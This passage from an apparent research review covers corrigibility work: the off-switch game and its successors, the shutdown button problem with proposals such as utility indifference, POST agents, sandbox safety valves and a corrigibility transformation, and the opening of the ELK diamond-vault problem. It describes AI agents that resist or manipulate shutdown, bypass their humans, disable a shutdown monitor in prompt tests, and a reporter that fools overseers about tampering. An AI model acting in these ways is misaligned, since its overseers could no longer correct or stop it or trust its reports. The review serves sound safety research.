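Giving "off" a value of zero is mathematically harmless, because U can measure how much better the action is than being off. But in the game, "off" is also safe and always available, which would not be true of a car at speed.

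Hadfield-Menell and colleagues named several of these limits. They considered it an important limitation that the human is the robot's only source of information, because a robot with another source might disable the switch, learn what it needs, and then decide for itself. They also planned to study sequences of decisions and robots with a mistaken model of the human. They suggested extensions such as adding a second human or making the human unsure what the robot plans to do.

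### Unreliable answers

In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) considered the normal distribution and the formula for human error unnatural in many cases. Their version keeps the original frame but lets the robot hold any belief about U and lets the human have different error rates for good and bad actions. They showed that five numbers determine the robot's best move: the probability that the action is good, its average value if good and if bad, and the human's reliability in each case. The formula 6 − 9.2e in the worked example is a special case of their result.

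In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) argues that the original result needs much stronger assumptions than it appears to. In one example, Rob, an AI assistant, is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice, and thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5 if Alice's answer always reflects what she wants. Because the possible harm is so small, asking first becomes the worse choice once her answers mislead Rob more than about 1.2% of the time, compared with a threshold of 35% in the worked example. Her answers might mislead him because the connection is noisy, or because she is lying or deceiving herself.

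The original paper had already shown that human error can make a robot stop waiting. Neth adds that wanting to learn is different from being willing to defer. If Alice's answers were wrong 2% of the time, Rob would lose nothing by listening to her as long as it remained free to ignore her, but it would not agree to be bound by her answer. The comparison with free information therefore fails, because a robot that defers learns something but also gives up some of its options.

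One could reply that Rob is right to ignore unreliable answers, and Neth accepts this if Rob's initial beliefs are reasonable. But the game was supposed to spare designers from writing down human preferences correctly, and they now have to give Rob correct initial beliefs about those preferences, which may be just as hard. This objection is stronger than the one based on the 1.2% figure, which depends on a convenient choice of numbers.

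Neth also questions whether an advanced AI system would always value information. An agent whose decision rule gives extra weight to the worst case may refuse free evidence because the evidence might mislead it. An agent might also doubt that it will update its beliefs correctly, since exact updating is computationally very hard. In Neth's view, designers must choose between strong assumptions, whose guarantees may not apply to real systems, and more realistic assumptions that guarantee little.

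### A robot that knows more than the human

In the original game, the human knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In this version, each player sees only part of the situation, and the robot sometimes does best by bypassing a perfectly rational human.

Their main example is about deleting files. The human's computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, with equal probability, and only the human knows which. The robot has a piece of code that is equally likely to be legacy or modern, and only the robot knows which. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it has these values:

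| Computer | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the robot always waits, a human with version 1.0 refuses, because running the code would be worth −1 on average. A human with version 2.0 approves. Across both versions, this policy is worth 1 on average. The pair can do better if the robot runs legacy code immediately and asks only about modern code. The human then knows that any code the robot asks about is modern, so they refuse it if they have version 1.0 and approve it if they have version 2.0. This policy is worth 1.75 on average.

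Giving the human more information can make the robot defer less. Garber and colleagues changed the example to include versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, and two types of code. When the human could see only the first digit of the version number, the best robot always waited. When the human could see the full number, the best robot waited for one type of code and ran the other without asking. The average payoff rose from 1 to 4/3, and the human made fewer of the decisions.

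Garber and colleagues also found when the original conclusion still holds. The robot can always wait without loss if the human knows everything the robot knows, and it never needs to wait if it knows everything the human knows. Both results hold even if neither player knows the whole situation.

In these examples the robot bypasses the human because this produces better outcomes for the human, so the bypass is not obviously a problem. Garber and colleagues reply that a payoff function may leave out things people care about. For instance, a person might value being asked. They also say that nobody knows how often situations like their examples arise in practice.

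### Preferences sent in advance

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, criticised Wängberg and colleagues' version for representing a human who errs as someone trying to bring about the worse outcome, and for having a robot that never learns the human's preferences. In the signalling game, the human first sends the robot a set of choices, such as which of two risotto recipes tastes better. The robot uses them to estimate what the human likes, then decides whether to adopt a new recipe, ask the human, or do nothing, in which case the human keeps the existing recipe. "Off" therefore means the status quo, and the robot has to estimate its value.

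As in the original analysis, a robot always does at least as well by asking a rational human, and it has a reason to ask a fallible one only if it is uncertain. Benavoli and colleagues also simulated 1,000 sets of preferences, each with 30 imperfect choices. A robot that made a single best estimate and ignored its uncertainty never asked. Penalizing each message changes the result, because a robot with no uncertainty then never asks even a rational human.

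*The Specification Trap* (2025) challenges the assumption, shared by all of these games, that people have a utility function for the robot to discover. If some human values cannot be compared with others, no single ranking exists, and a robot that is unsure which ranking is correct is still wrong to assume that one is. Benavoli and colleagues partly address this by letting the human have several competing utilities. This barely changes their conclusions, but it can leave the robot unable to rank its options.

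### Deference as a separate goal

In the original game, a robot defers only because it expects deference to help the human. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) rewards the robot directly for deferring. The robot has five goals, in descending order of weight: waiting for the human, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing its task. It scores +1 on the first goal if it waits, and −1 if it acts at once or switches itself off. Nayebi sets the weights so that no gain on the other four goals could make up for failing to wait.

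Nayebi proves that this robot always waits when it can, no matter how much it knows or how unreliable the human is. The result holds in Garber and colleagues' game and for the kind of human error Wängberg and colleagues modelled. Nayebi also extends the guarantee to sequences of decisions and to agents that create copies of themselves. For a robot that has learned the five goals imperfectly, Nayebi proves an upper bound on the probability of failure.

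The design gives up the original explanation of why a helpful robot would defer. A self-driving car built this way would also defer to the toddler. Nayebi shows that a robot can accept correction and still do more harm than good, so the proof that the robot benefits people also assumes that the human switches it off whenever that is the better choice given what the human knows, and that being off is not harmful on average.

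### Many decisions

In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) replaced the single decision with a long series. At each step, an AI system chooses whether to act or ask, and a human chooses at the same time whether to trust it or oversee it. If the AI asks and the human oversees, the human can substitute a different action or shut the system down. The human cannot intervene when the AI chooses to act. Overman and Bayati included this restriction to isolate the AI's incentive to defer.

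The paper's main theorem gives two conditions under which the AI cannot gain by acting more independently if this would leave the human worse off. Both players' incentives must follow a common measure, and the human must get no separate benefit from being asked. The theorem is almost trivial when the two players share a reward, as they do in the main experiments.

In one experiment, researchers added lava to a grid after an AI had learned an efficient route across it. The AI then learned when to ask a simulated human for help, while the human learned when to oversee. Violations fell from about 15% to zero, even though the human corrected the AI by choosing at random among moves that avoided the lava. In another experiment, two language models played the AI and the human in 144 scenarios involving tools such as email and smart locks. After training, the AI asked at 99.4% of risky steps and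 3.9% of safe ones. Nobody has yet tested the arrangement with real people as overseers.

The Oversight Game's shared reward penalises unsafe actions, so the designer has to specify in advance which actions are unsafe. The original off-switch game assumed that people cannot write down everything they want. The Oversight Game can handle long tasks partly because it leaves out that difficulty.

### What the successors changed

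The table compares these six papers with the original frame. The coding is this report's own, and some entries are debatable.

| Successor | One human | One robot | One decision | Robot aims at the human's good | Human is the only source of information | Single, harmless "off" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wängberg and colleagues | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Garber and colleagues | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept | Changed: robot has private information | Partly: its value can vary |
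| Benavoli and colleagues | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept, but the human also sends preferences | Partly: it means the status quo |
| Nayebi | Kept | Changed: robot can create copies | Changed | Changed: deference comes first | Changed: robot has private information | Partly: its value can vary |
| Overman and Bayati | Kept | Kept | Changed | Partly: rewards can differ | Changed: neither player learns preferences | Changed: correction can replace shutdown |
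| Neth | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept, but answers can mislead | Kept |

The table leaves out some earlier work. According to Garber and colleagues, Carey relaxed the assumption that both players have the same payoffs in 2018. In 2022, Freedman and Gleave relaxed the assumptions that the robot decides only once and that asking is free. The table covers only changes to the six assumptions, so the row for Wängberg and colleagues looks empty.

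### Fixation or ordinary testing?

Most of this work looks like ordinary testing of assumptions rather than fixation, which is an unnoticed bias. The researchers usually named the assumption they were changing and proved what followed. They also knew of other approaches. Wängberg and colleagues listed three alternatives to uncertainty, including making the agent indifferent to shutdown or unable to learn that it could happen. Benavoli and colleagues adopted the game's utilitarian perspective but wrote that they might find it problematic.

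The results also went against the game's original message that uncertainty keeps robots obedient. Garber and colleagues found conditions in which it does not, and so did Neth. A fixated field would be expected to produce new versions that supported the message. Stuart Russell, one of the game's four inventors, helped to show the model's limits as an author of the paper by Garber and colleagues.

The shared problem made these corrections easier to interpret. Because Garber and colleagues kept most of the original game, they could trace the change in the robot's behaviour to what each player knows. Nayebi could then prove a result about their game without inventing a new one. If each team had started with its own model of shutdown, it would have been much harder to tell whether they disagreed or were studying different things.

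However, all six papers keep a single human, which is some sign of a persistent frame. If two people disagreed about whether to switch a robot off, its designer would have to decide whose instruction counts, and "the human's good" would no longer have a clear meaning. This omission is serious because a company's AI system may well answer to developers, managers and customers at once. Researchers have not overlooked it entirely, since the original paper suggested adding a second human. Incentives may explain the omission better than fixation does, because two-player games are easier to analyse.

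That explanation also fits the slow arrival of some changes. The original paper suggested making the human unsure of the robot's plans, but eight years later, in 2024, Garber and colleagues wrote that almost all analysis of the shutdown problem still assumed a fully informed human. Researchers knew about the idea but had neglected it.

The treatment of "off" is a better candidate for fixation. The original paper did not list it among its limits, and most later papers changed the value of "off" without discussing whether a robot should have more than one way to be stopped. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), which starts from a different goal, preserving people's power, gives a robot separate pause and destroy buttons. Under some of the conditions it simulates, the robot enables the pause button but not the destroy button. A model with only one kind of "off" cannot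 represent that behaviour. This is only one example, and the paper's authors may well have known the off-switch game.

All six papers set out to extend or criticise the game, so they were also bound to resemble it to some extent. Researchers who rejected its frame would have written about something else. Overman and Bayati, for example, describe work on AI control, which develops safeguards against systems that may be trying to subvert them and so does not assume that the robot aims at the human's good. Some researchers are also combining frames. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) studies the assistance game together with the shutdown problem, while *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) examines whether formal results about shutdown support fears of catastrophe. The game's successors therefore give little reason to think that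 the game has kept the wider field from considering other approaches.

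## The shutdown button problem

The off-switch game is a model of why a robot that is trying to help might leave its switch alone. The shutdown problem is broader because it also covers agents with the wrong goals. The task is to design a capable agent that shuts down when asked and does not try to influence whether anyone asks. Researchers have proposed very different solutions since 2015, which makes the problem a useful test of whether a shared toy problem causes a field to fixate on one solution.

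### The original version

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, introduced the problem as a small part of a larger one. They call an agent corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it, and they list four broad requirements:

- It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
- It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
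- It tends to repair safety measures that break, such as shutdown buttons, or at least reports the damage.
- It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it, even as it modifies itself or creates other agents.

Most goals work against these requirements, because the coffee-fetching robot's reason for resisting shutdown is also a reason to resist changes to its goal.

Soares and colleagues rejected two easy answers. The first was to make the agent uncertain about its goal. An agent told to maximise people's inner satisfaction, whatever that turns out to involve, might investigate whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people. The second was to penalise deception. An agent that gains from misleading its programmers would then have a reason to search for methods that the penalty does not cover. They compared adding such a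 penalty to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element. They wanted an agent with no incentive to resist, rather than one that has the incentive but cannot act on it.

The button model reduces the problem to three steps. The agent acts, the programmers either press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. The designer must combine a utility function for normal work with one that rewards shutting down. The resulting agent should shut down after a press, have no reason to prevent or cause a press, build only agents that also obey, and otherwise do its work. Soares and colleagues wanted "a small, formalized model" of corrigibility and did not expect anyone to fit such buttons to real agents.

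An example shows why the obvious combination fails. Suppose normal work is worth 10, shutting down after a press is worth c, and the programmers have a 50% chance of pressing the button. The agent can give up 1 unit of work to manipulate them, either lowering that chance to 10% or raising it to 90%.

| Agent's choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5c |
| Prevent a press | 0.9 × 9 + 0.1c |
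| Cause a press | 0.1 × 9 + 0.9c |

The agent does better by preventing a press than by leaving the button alone if c is below 7.75, and better by causing one if c is above 10.25. Soares and colleagues proved the general version of both results. The safe range shrinks as the agent loses less by manipulating the button, and if it loses nothing, only c = 10 works.

### Utility indifference

Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote the paper, had already suggested a way to hit that exact value. In *Utility indifference* (2010), he imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of defection. A very intelligent AI would take control of the detonator or the person, unless it did not care whether the explosion happened.

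In the button model, the designer adds a correction to the shutdown payoff. For every first action, the correction makes a press worth exactly as much as the agent expects to get if nobody presses the button. The value of an action then reduces to

E[normal utility | nobody presses the button]

The agent therefore behaves as if it were certain that the button will never be pressed. Soares and colleagues judged this inadequate, partly because an agent that expects never to need a shutdown mechanism has no use for one, and will leave it out of a successor if doing so saves even a little effort.

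The agent can also gain by arranging when button presses happen. Suppose it trades on a market that is equally likely to rise, earning it 100, or fall, earning it nothing. If presses are unrelated to the market, trading is worth 50. If the agent can get the programmers to press the button whenever the market falls, then the market has risen whenever they do not press it, and trading appears to be worth 100. The agent would pay up to 50 for this arrangement, even though it leads to shutdown half the time.

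### Three requirements and a theorem

Most recent work uses the version of the problem that the philosopher Elliott Thornley set out in *The shutdown problem* (2024). He asks for an agent that shuts down when someone presses the button, does not try to prevent or cause a press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. The agent does not have to repair the button, accept other modifications or build only obedient successors. One of the two objections to utility indifference therefore does not apply to this narrower problem, although the underlying difficulty remains in practice.

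Thornley considers an agent that can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. These choices change only the probability of a press. The main theorem states that an agent that prefers what will happen if the button stays unpressed will reliably try to prevent a press, while one that prefers what will happen after a press will reliably try to cause it. It rests on six conditions:

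- The agent's preference between two options does not depend on what else is available.
- If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- It prefers a higher chance of the better of two outcomes.
- It does not mind swapping one possible outcome for another that it likes equally.
- It predicts its own later choices and uses those predictions to choose now.
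- It cares about the results of tampering with the button, and attaches no importance to the tampering itself.

With the probabilities used above, an agent that prefers to keep running has a 50% chance of doing so if it leaves the button alone and a 90% chance if it interferes, so it must interfere.

Two further theorems make the result harder to avoid. The first shows that an agent that discriminates finely enough between outcomes to be useful will often have a preference about whether the button is pressed. The second shows that an agent that cares enough about the future to be useful will also give something up now to influence whether the button is pressed later, and the more patient it is, the more it will give up.

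Thornley presents the theorems as a guide to solutions, since an agent that reliably leaves the button alone must violate at least one of their conditions. A designer can ask of each condition whether a useful agent could violate it. On a first look, Thornley found no condition that was clearly both feasible and helpful to violate.

Carey and Everitt's *Human Control* (2023) also studies a single yes-or-no shutdown instruction, because a system that has shut down is unlikely to resist further corrections. But in their version, an agent solves the problem only if the human can expect to end up no worse off. They therefore also consider whether the agent keeps the human well enough informed to know when to request shutdown, and whether shutting down does any harm.

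### Agents that are neutral about how long they run

Thornley's own solution drops the assumption that preferences are complete. If an agent with complete preferences has no preference between a short life and a long one, any small improvement to the long one will make the agent prefer it. With incomplete preferences, the lack of preference can survive such an improvement. For example, someone may have no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, or between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, and still prefer mint with chips to plain mint.

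In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes training agents to have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). A trajectory is roughly the agent's life up to shutdown. The agent may prefer one five-hour life to another, but has no preference between any five-hour life and any six-hour life. Thornley defines preference by behaviour, so an agent lacks a preference between two options if it chooses between them at random.

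Thornley proves that POST and some other conditions together imply a property called neutrality. A neutral agent will not give anything up to change the probability of each lifespan. It behaves roughly as if it were certain that it could not affect when it is shut down. The method should work with almost any other goals, even if the agent wants only to make paperclips. Thornley calls it a third line of defence, in case training fails both to make agents do what people want and to make them averse to resisting shutdown.

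One objection is that a trader could exploit an agent with incomplete preferences through a series of deals, which would give the agent a reason to complete its preferences. Thornley replies that the agent can protect itself by making a plan and sticking to it. Some philosophers consider sticking to the plan irrational, but a designer only needs it to be possible for the agent to do so.

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, tested a way of training such agents in a gridworld, a simple maze of squares. The agent collects coins and can enter a square that delays shutdown. It goes through the same maze many times, without remembering how long its earlier runs lasted. The reward for a coin is

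λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here i is the number of the current run, a is how many times the agent has already chosen this length, and k is the number of lengths available. The coin is worth c, and m is the most the agent could collect in a run of this length. The constant λ is below 1, so repeating a length reduces the reward.

Suppose λ is 0.9, there are two lengths and the agent has chosen the short one ten times in a row. Choosing it again earns 0.59 times the basic reward, while switching to the long one earns 1.69 times the basic reward. An agent that remembered its past choices would alternate, but one without a memory does best by choosing each length half the time and then collecting all it can.

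*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) extended this from one maze to 976 training mazes, counting rotated and shifted copies, and tested the agents on 200 others. Neutrality measures how randomly the agent chooses between two run lengths, from 0 for a fixed choice to 1 for an even one. Usefulness is the share of the available coins the agent collects, given the length of its run.

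| Training algorithm | Reward | Neutrality | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Ordinary | 0 | 0.67 |
| PPO | Neutral | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| A2C | Ordinary | 0 | 0.64 |
| A2C | Neutral | 0.77 | 0.74 |

A constant 79–21 split would score about 0.75, so the agents' choices were far from fixed but not quite even. The higher usefulness surprised the researchers, who suspect that randomness stopped the agents from memorising the training mazes, where ordinary agents did better.

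Choosing at random between two labelled lengths is very different from refusing to resist shutdown. The team's June 2026 update, also called *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, tested something closer. In one example, a language model drafts a speech for a mayor. If it doesn't try to influence when it is shut down, it has a 60% chance of an early shutdown with a draft that scores 4, and a 40% chance of a late shutdown with a draft that scores 9, for an average of 6. If it spends time making late shutdown more likely, the chances become 30% and 70%, but the scores fall to 3 and 8, for an average of 6.5. A model that maximises its average score would interfere, but a neutral model would not, because interfering makes the draft worse whether shutdown comes early or late.

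Across 500 such prompts, training reduced the average probability of interfering from 0.62 to 0.30 in a small Qwen model and from 0.42 to 0.23 in a small Llama model. The models had trained only on choices that involved no chance, so the effect carried over to a new kind of problem. But 0.30 is still well above zero, and the Llama model also became less likely to influence shutdown when doing so would have improved its work at either length.

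### Agents that want to shut down

A different group of proposals drops the rule that an agent must not try to bring about its own shutdown. *Shutdown-Seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) suggests making shutdown the agent's final goal. People keep the button out of the agent's reach and press it in return for useful work. If the agent becomes capable enough to escape their control, it will use that ability to shut itself down, so the goal works as a tripwire. Soares and colleagues had warned that such an agent might threaten or manipulate people into pressing the button, but Goldstein and Robinson think this problem is less serious than it looks.

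Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, adds a physical arrangement in which the AI sits inside two nested sandboxes, or restricted computing environments. The outer sandbox is as strong as possible, while the inner one is deliberately weak and has a simple shutdown button just outside it. Any ability that would worry the designers should also give the AI a quick way to reach the button. For example, visiting a particular public website once could open the inner sandbox, so an AI that gained unrestricted web access would use that access to shut itself down. An AI that cannot get out of the inner sandbox works on a secondary goal instead.

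This design requires people to anticipate every dangerous ability, but it does not rely on them to notice that an AI has become dangerous or to be willing to give up its benefits. Conitzer writes that a safety proof would need four assumptions: there is an easier way out for each danger, capabilities do not jump past the warning stage, the AI presses the button as soon as it can, and people then stop building stronger systems. The last assumption may be the weakest, since a company whose product keeps switching itself off has a reason to strengthen the inner sandbox. Conitzer also worries that society might come to depend on an AI that eventually finds its way out.

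### Rewarding the agent as if it had refused

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026; revised from 2025 work) modifies a goal so that an agent pursuing it will accept shutdown and other changes. The designer first lets the agent refuse a change without penalty, so it has no reason to put effort into preventing one. The designer then rewards each action according to how well it would have served the original goal if the agent had refused, and adds a small bonus for accepting. The agent receives this reward as soon as it chooses an action, and gives no weight to anything that happens later.

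Hudson's main example is an agent that must cross a square where it may receive a shutdown request. It can go straight to its target or take a detour to disable the requests. With made-up values and a bonus of 0.1, the transformation works as follows:

| Action | Original value | New value |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight and refuse shutdown | 10 | 10 |
| Go straight and accept shutdown | 5 | 10.1 |
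| Disable requests, then refuse | 8 | 8 |
| Disable requests, then accept | 8 | 8.1 |

Going straight and accepting shutdown is now the best choice. Hudson proves that, until somebody requests a change, the modified agent does as well on the original goal as an unmodified one. An extension covers agents that the modified agent creates, but it assumes designers can list the actions that would create disobedient agents.

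In a gridworld based on this example, the transformation usually produced the intended behaviour, while other training methods almost never did. Hudson also gave three language models coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating, and told them that a monitor would shut them down if it detected that they intended to cheat. When the prompt gave passing the tests as the goal and mentioned that the models could disable the monitor, they disabled it 73% of the time. When the prompt described the transformed goal, the rate fell to 1%. The models still cheated about 92% of the time, as intended, because the method removes resistance to correction without changing the original goal. But Hudson tested the models only with prompts, so the experiment shows that they can follow a description of the goal. Training a model to have that goal would be a harder test.

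### Variety within a shared frame

These proposals give the agent very different attitudes to shutdown. It may be indifferent to shutdown, neutral about its timing, eager for it or rewarded for complying, and in the off-switch game it treats a shutdown request as information. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* lists other proposals, such as an agent whose goals expire after a set time. If the button problem had fixated researchers on one solution, their proposals should resemble the 2015 paper's utility indifference more than they do.

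Sharing a problem may have increased the variety of proposals. Thornley arrived at POST by proving which assumptions cause the problem and then looking for one to drop. Researchers also knew about rival proposals and criticised them in common terms. Hudson, for instance, objects that a POST agent may treat a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as a certainty, because it ignores how likely each lifespan is.

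The problem frame varies less. Most proposals involve one agent and one source of commands, and nearly all base the solution on what the agent wants. Thornley assumes that all people want the same things, and admits in a footnote that this is false. This focus on what the agent wants goes back at least to the 2015 toaster argument against designs that merely restrain an agent. Soares and colleagues gave their reasons, so the focus began as a choice rather than fixation, though later researchers may have inherited it without weighing those reasons. Conitzer's sandboxes are a partial exception.

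Papers have also differed in which requirements they cover. Thornley set aside the question of successors, but Hudson returned to it, as did Nayebi in work on the off-switch game. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* adds an explicit shutdown instruction to the assistance game, so that the robot can block or cause its own shutdown. The paper requires the human's preferences about outcomes to be independent of their preferences about shutdown.

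### Thorstad's objection to the button

In June 2026 the philosopher David Thorstad argued that the problem's framing is misleading. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* considers only cases where an agent's actions would cause human extinction or a comparable disaster. Thorstad replaces the button with a request and drops the rule against the agent encouraging shutdown, since an agent about to cause a disaster arguably should encourage it.

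A shutdown request changes the analysis because the agent can learn from it. Thorstad compares the agent to a dog that picks up something disgusting on a walk. The dog prefers to eat it until its owner says to drop it, and then prefers to drop it. In Thorstad's view, Thornley's theorem describes only what the agent prefers before it receives any request.

Suppose an agent thinks continuing has a 99.9% chance of being worth 10 and a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster worth −1,000. Continuing is worth about 9 on average, and shutting down is worth 0. If an urgent request raises the agent's estimate of the risk to 5%, continuing is worth −40.5, and the agent should want to stop. An agent that respects people's wishes may also care whether it defies a request, apart from the consequences, which would violate Thornley's condition that tampering does not matter in itself.

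Both replies assume that the agent gives human interests some weight. A paperclip maximiser would learn from the request that people want it to stop, but would have no reason to do so. The 2015 example of the agent that drugs people raises the same difficulty, because it could understand the request perfectly and still pursue its mistaken idea of satisfaction. Thorstad accepts that agents will not always do what people want, but thinks this is far from showing that an agent would ignore emphatic warnings and cause a catastrophe. Thorstad's own dog, for example, often disobeys but will not eat its owner. The disagreement is therefore about how badly training could go wrong, and neither the button nor the request can settle that question.

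Thorstad makes a similar complaint about a 2023 theorem by Krakovna and Kramar, who assume that an agent is equally likely to learn any goal that fits its training, regardless of how that goal would make it act in new situations. Thorstad objects that, by this reasoning, an agent that has learned not to steal garden snakes could just as easily steal an albino one. He also thinks the experimental evidence is too limited, including tests by Schlatter and colleagues in which some language models avoided shutdown to finish a task.

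### What neutrality costs

Thorstad also argues that solutions designed for the button can make agents much less useful. The example is a gridworld with two coins, where a run lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses a button that delays shutdown. We assume that the agent can reach one coin in two steps and both in five.

| Agent | Chance of a long run | Average number of coins | Usefulness score |
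|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100% | 2 | 1 |
| Neutral | 50% | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.5 | 0.5 × 1/1 + 0.5 × 2/2 = 1 |

The neutral agent collects a quarter fewer coins but gets the same score, because the score compares each run only with others of the same length. If the long run offered 101 coins, the neutral agent would average 51, a loss of 50. Thorstad notes that the loss can grow without limit. As a share of the total, though, it cannot exceed half when there are two equally likely lengths. With ten lengths, it could approach 90%.

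Cullen and colleagues had raised this problem themselves two months earlier. They agree that the average number of coins is closer to the everyday meaning of usefulness. But an agent that maximised it would always choose the longer run, and they think such an agent is liable to resist shutdown. They also rely on Thornley's argument that neutral agents can be useful in the ordinary sense because, in the real world, almost any action leaves some chance of both an early and a late shutdown. The agent then does not need to choose a run length at random, and does its best work given that shutdown might come at any time.

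This answers the charge of random behaviour, but some loss remains. In the mayor's speech example, a neutral agent gives up half a point. The loss in the coin gridworld could be larger than Thorstad calculated. Suppose that pressing the button leads to a long run 99% of the time, and leaving it alone does so 1% of the time. Suppose also that a long run yields two coins either way, but a short run yields one coin if the agent leaves the button alone and none if it presses it. A neutral agent will never press the button, because pressing makes a short run worse and a long run no better. It will average 1.01 coins, whereas pressing would average 1.98. Designers could avoid much of this loss by letting people decide when an agent should run for longer. Cullen and colleagues plan to measure ordinary usefulness but have not yet done so.

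The objection about performance loss also does not apply to every solution to the button problem. Thorstad illustrates it with POST. Hudson criticises POST for the same reason, but claims that an alternative loses no performance before a shutdown request arrives. If Hudson's result holds up in trained systems, high performance loss is a weakness of POST rather than of the way the problem is framed.

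### Beyond reward maximisation

In *Demanding and Designing Aligned Cognitive Architectures* (2021), the independent researcher Koen Holtman criticised a different part of the framing, the treatment of useful intelligence as nothing more than reward maximisation. Holtman described designs that combine reward maximisation with other components, and argued that fashions in machine learning draw attention away from options that are technically workable but unpopular.

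One such option is counterfactual planning, which Holtman developed in another 2021 paper. The agent plans in a deliberately inaccurate model of the world, such as one in which people's commands can never change its goal. It then carries out the planned actions in the real world, where the commands do work. Because the agent would gain nothing by blocking a command in the planning model, it has no reason to spend effort blocking one.

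The complaint fits the 2015 paper well, because Soares and colleagues studied only agents that maximise expected utility. It fits later work less well. POST gives up the single ranking of outcomes that utility maximisation requires, although researchers still use rewards to train agents to satisfy it. Hudson's transformation also resembles counterfactual planning, since it values actions as if the agent had refused every change. Holtman's explanation was fashion, which is closer to incentives than to fixation.

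## The diamond vault problem and its prize contest

Over about ten years, researchers chose to work on the shutdown problem on their own initiative. In early 2022, by contrast, the Alignment Research Center, a new organisation with two researchers, offered money to anyone who could make progress on a single toy problem and gave every entrant the same worked examples. The contest is the closest alignment research has come to a field experiment on fixation, although nobody designed it as one.

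### The vault and the reporter

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine a vault that protects a diamond, with an AI operating its traps and other machinery. The core of the AI is a predictor that takes the camera footage so far and a possible plan, and predicts what the camera will show if the AI carries out the plan. People judge the predicted footage, and the AI learns to search for plans whose results they will like.

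Many of these plans are too complicated for people to follow. One plan might swap the diamond for a fake, or make the camera show a picture of the real one, and the predicted footage would still look perfect. Christiano and colleagues argue that the predictor must in some sense know about the tampering, since it could not otherwise predict what the camera would show. They call the problem of getting a model to reveal such facts "eliciting latent knowledge" (ELK).

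They propose adding a reporter, a component that reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People can train it only on cases they understand, because in other cases they might mark a false answer as correct. At least two kinds of reporter would pass this training. A direct translator puts what the predictor's calculations represent into human terms. A human simulator looks only at the plan and the footage, and answers with what a person watching would believe.

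| Situation | Camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond safe | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| Obvious theft | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| Theft hidden by tampering | Diamond | No | Yes |

Training covers only the first two situations, where both reporters get full marks. If the trainers make a mistake, the human simulator scores higher than the other reporter because it copies the mistake.

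The problem deliberately leaves out a great deal, including conflicts within human values and the incentives of powerful agents. It also covers only questions with a clear right answer. Christiano and colleagues considered installing more cameras, but did not want safety to depend on a race between the sensors and an AI looking for ways to fool them.

### Proposing and refuting strategies

Christiano and colleagues describe their method as a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a strategy for training the reporter. The breaker describes a possible world in which the strategy might fail, and the builder says what a good reporter would do there. The breaker then describes a bad reporter that the training could produce instead. The builder can object that the scenario is inconsistent, but not that it is unlikely. To win, the breaker must show that the reporter gives a plainly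 wrong answer even though the model has the information needed to answer correctly.

One round uses the order of the predictor's computations. Suppose the predictor models events in ten steps, with a robber taking the diamond at step 5 and the footage finished at step 10. The direct translator can answer at step 5, but the human simulator needs the finished footage. The builder therefore penalises reporters that rely on late steps.

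The breaker imagines a more careful robber, who rigs the camera at step 3 so that it will show the diamond whatever happens. At that point the theft is still uncertain, but it is already clear that a person watching will notice nothing. A bad reporter could say "yes" as soon as it finds either that the diamond will be safe or that people will believe it is, so it would answer at step 3, two steps before the honest reporter. If this shortcut ever saves time in training, the penalty favours the wrong reporter, and the builder needs a new idea.

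Christiano and colleagues say that rounds like this let them test many strategies on paper in the time it would take to implement one. But the method also rejects strategies that fail only in improbable worlds, and their own list of what they would try in practice includes several ideas they had refuted. Many different models can also fit the same data, so a workable solution may have to rely on how AI systems usually turn out, and the rules of the game do not allow that.

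The main text of the report takes nine strategies through this process. Four concern the training data:

- using only easy questions;
- asking about tampering that a human operator carried out;
- giving people AI assistants to improve their understanding;
- having people adopt whichever model of the world predicts best.

The other five penalise a reporter for being complex, being slow, relying on late steps, working with many different predictors, or giving inconsistent answers across cases.

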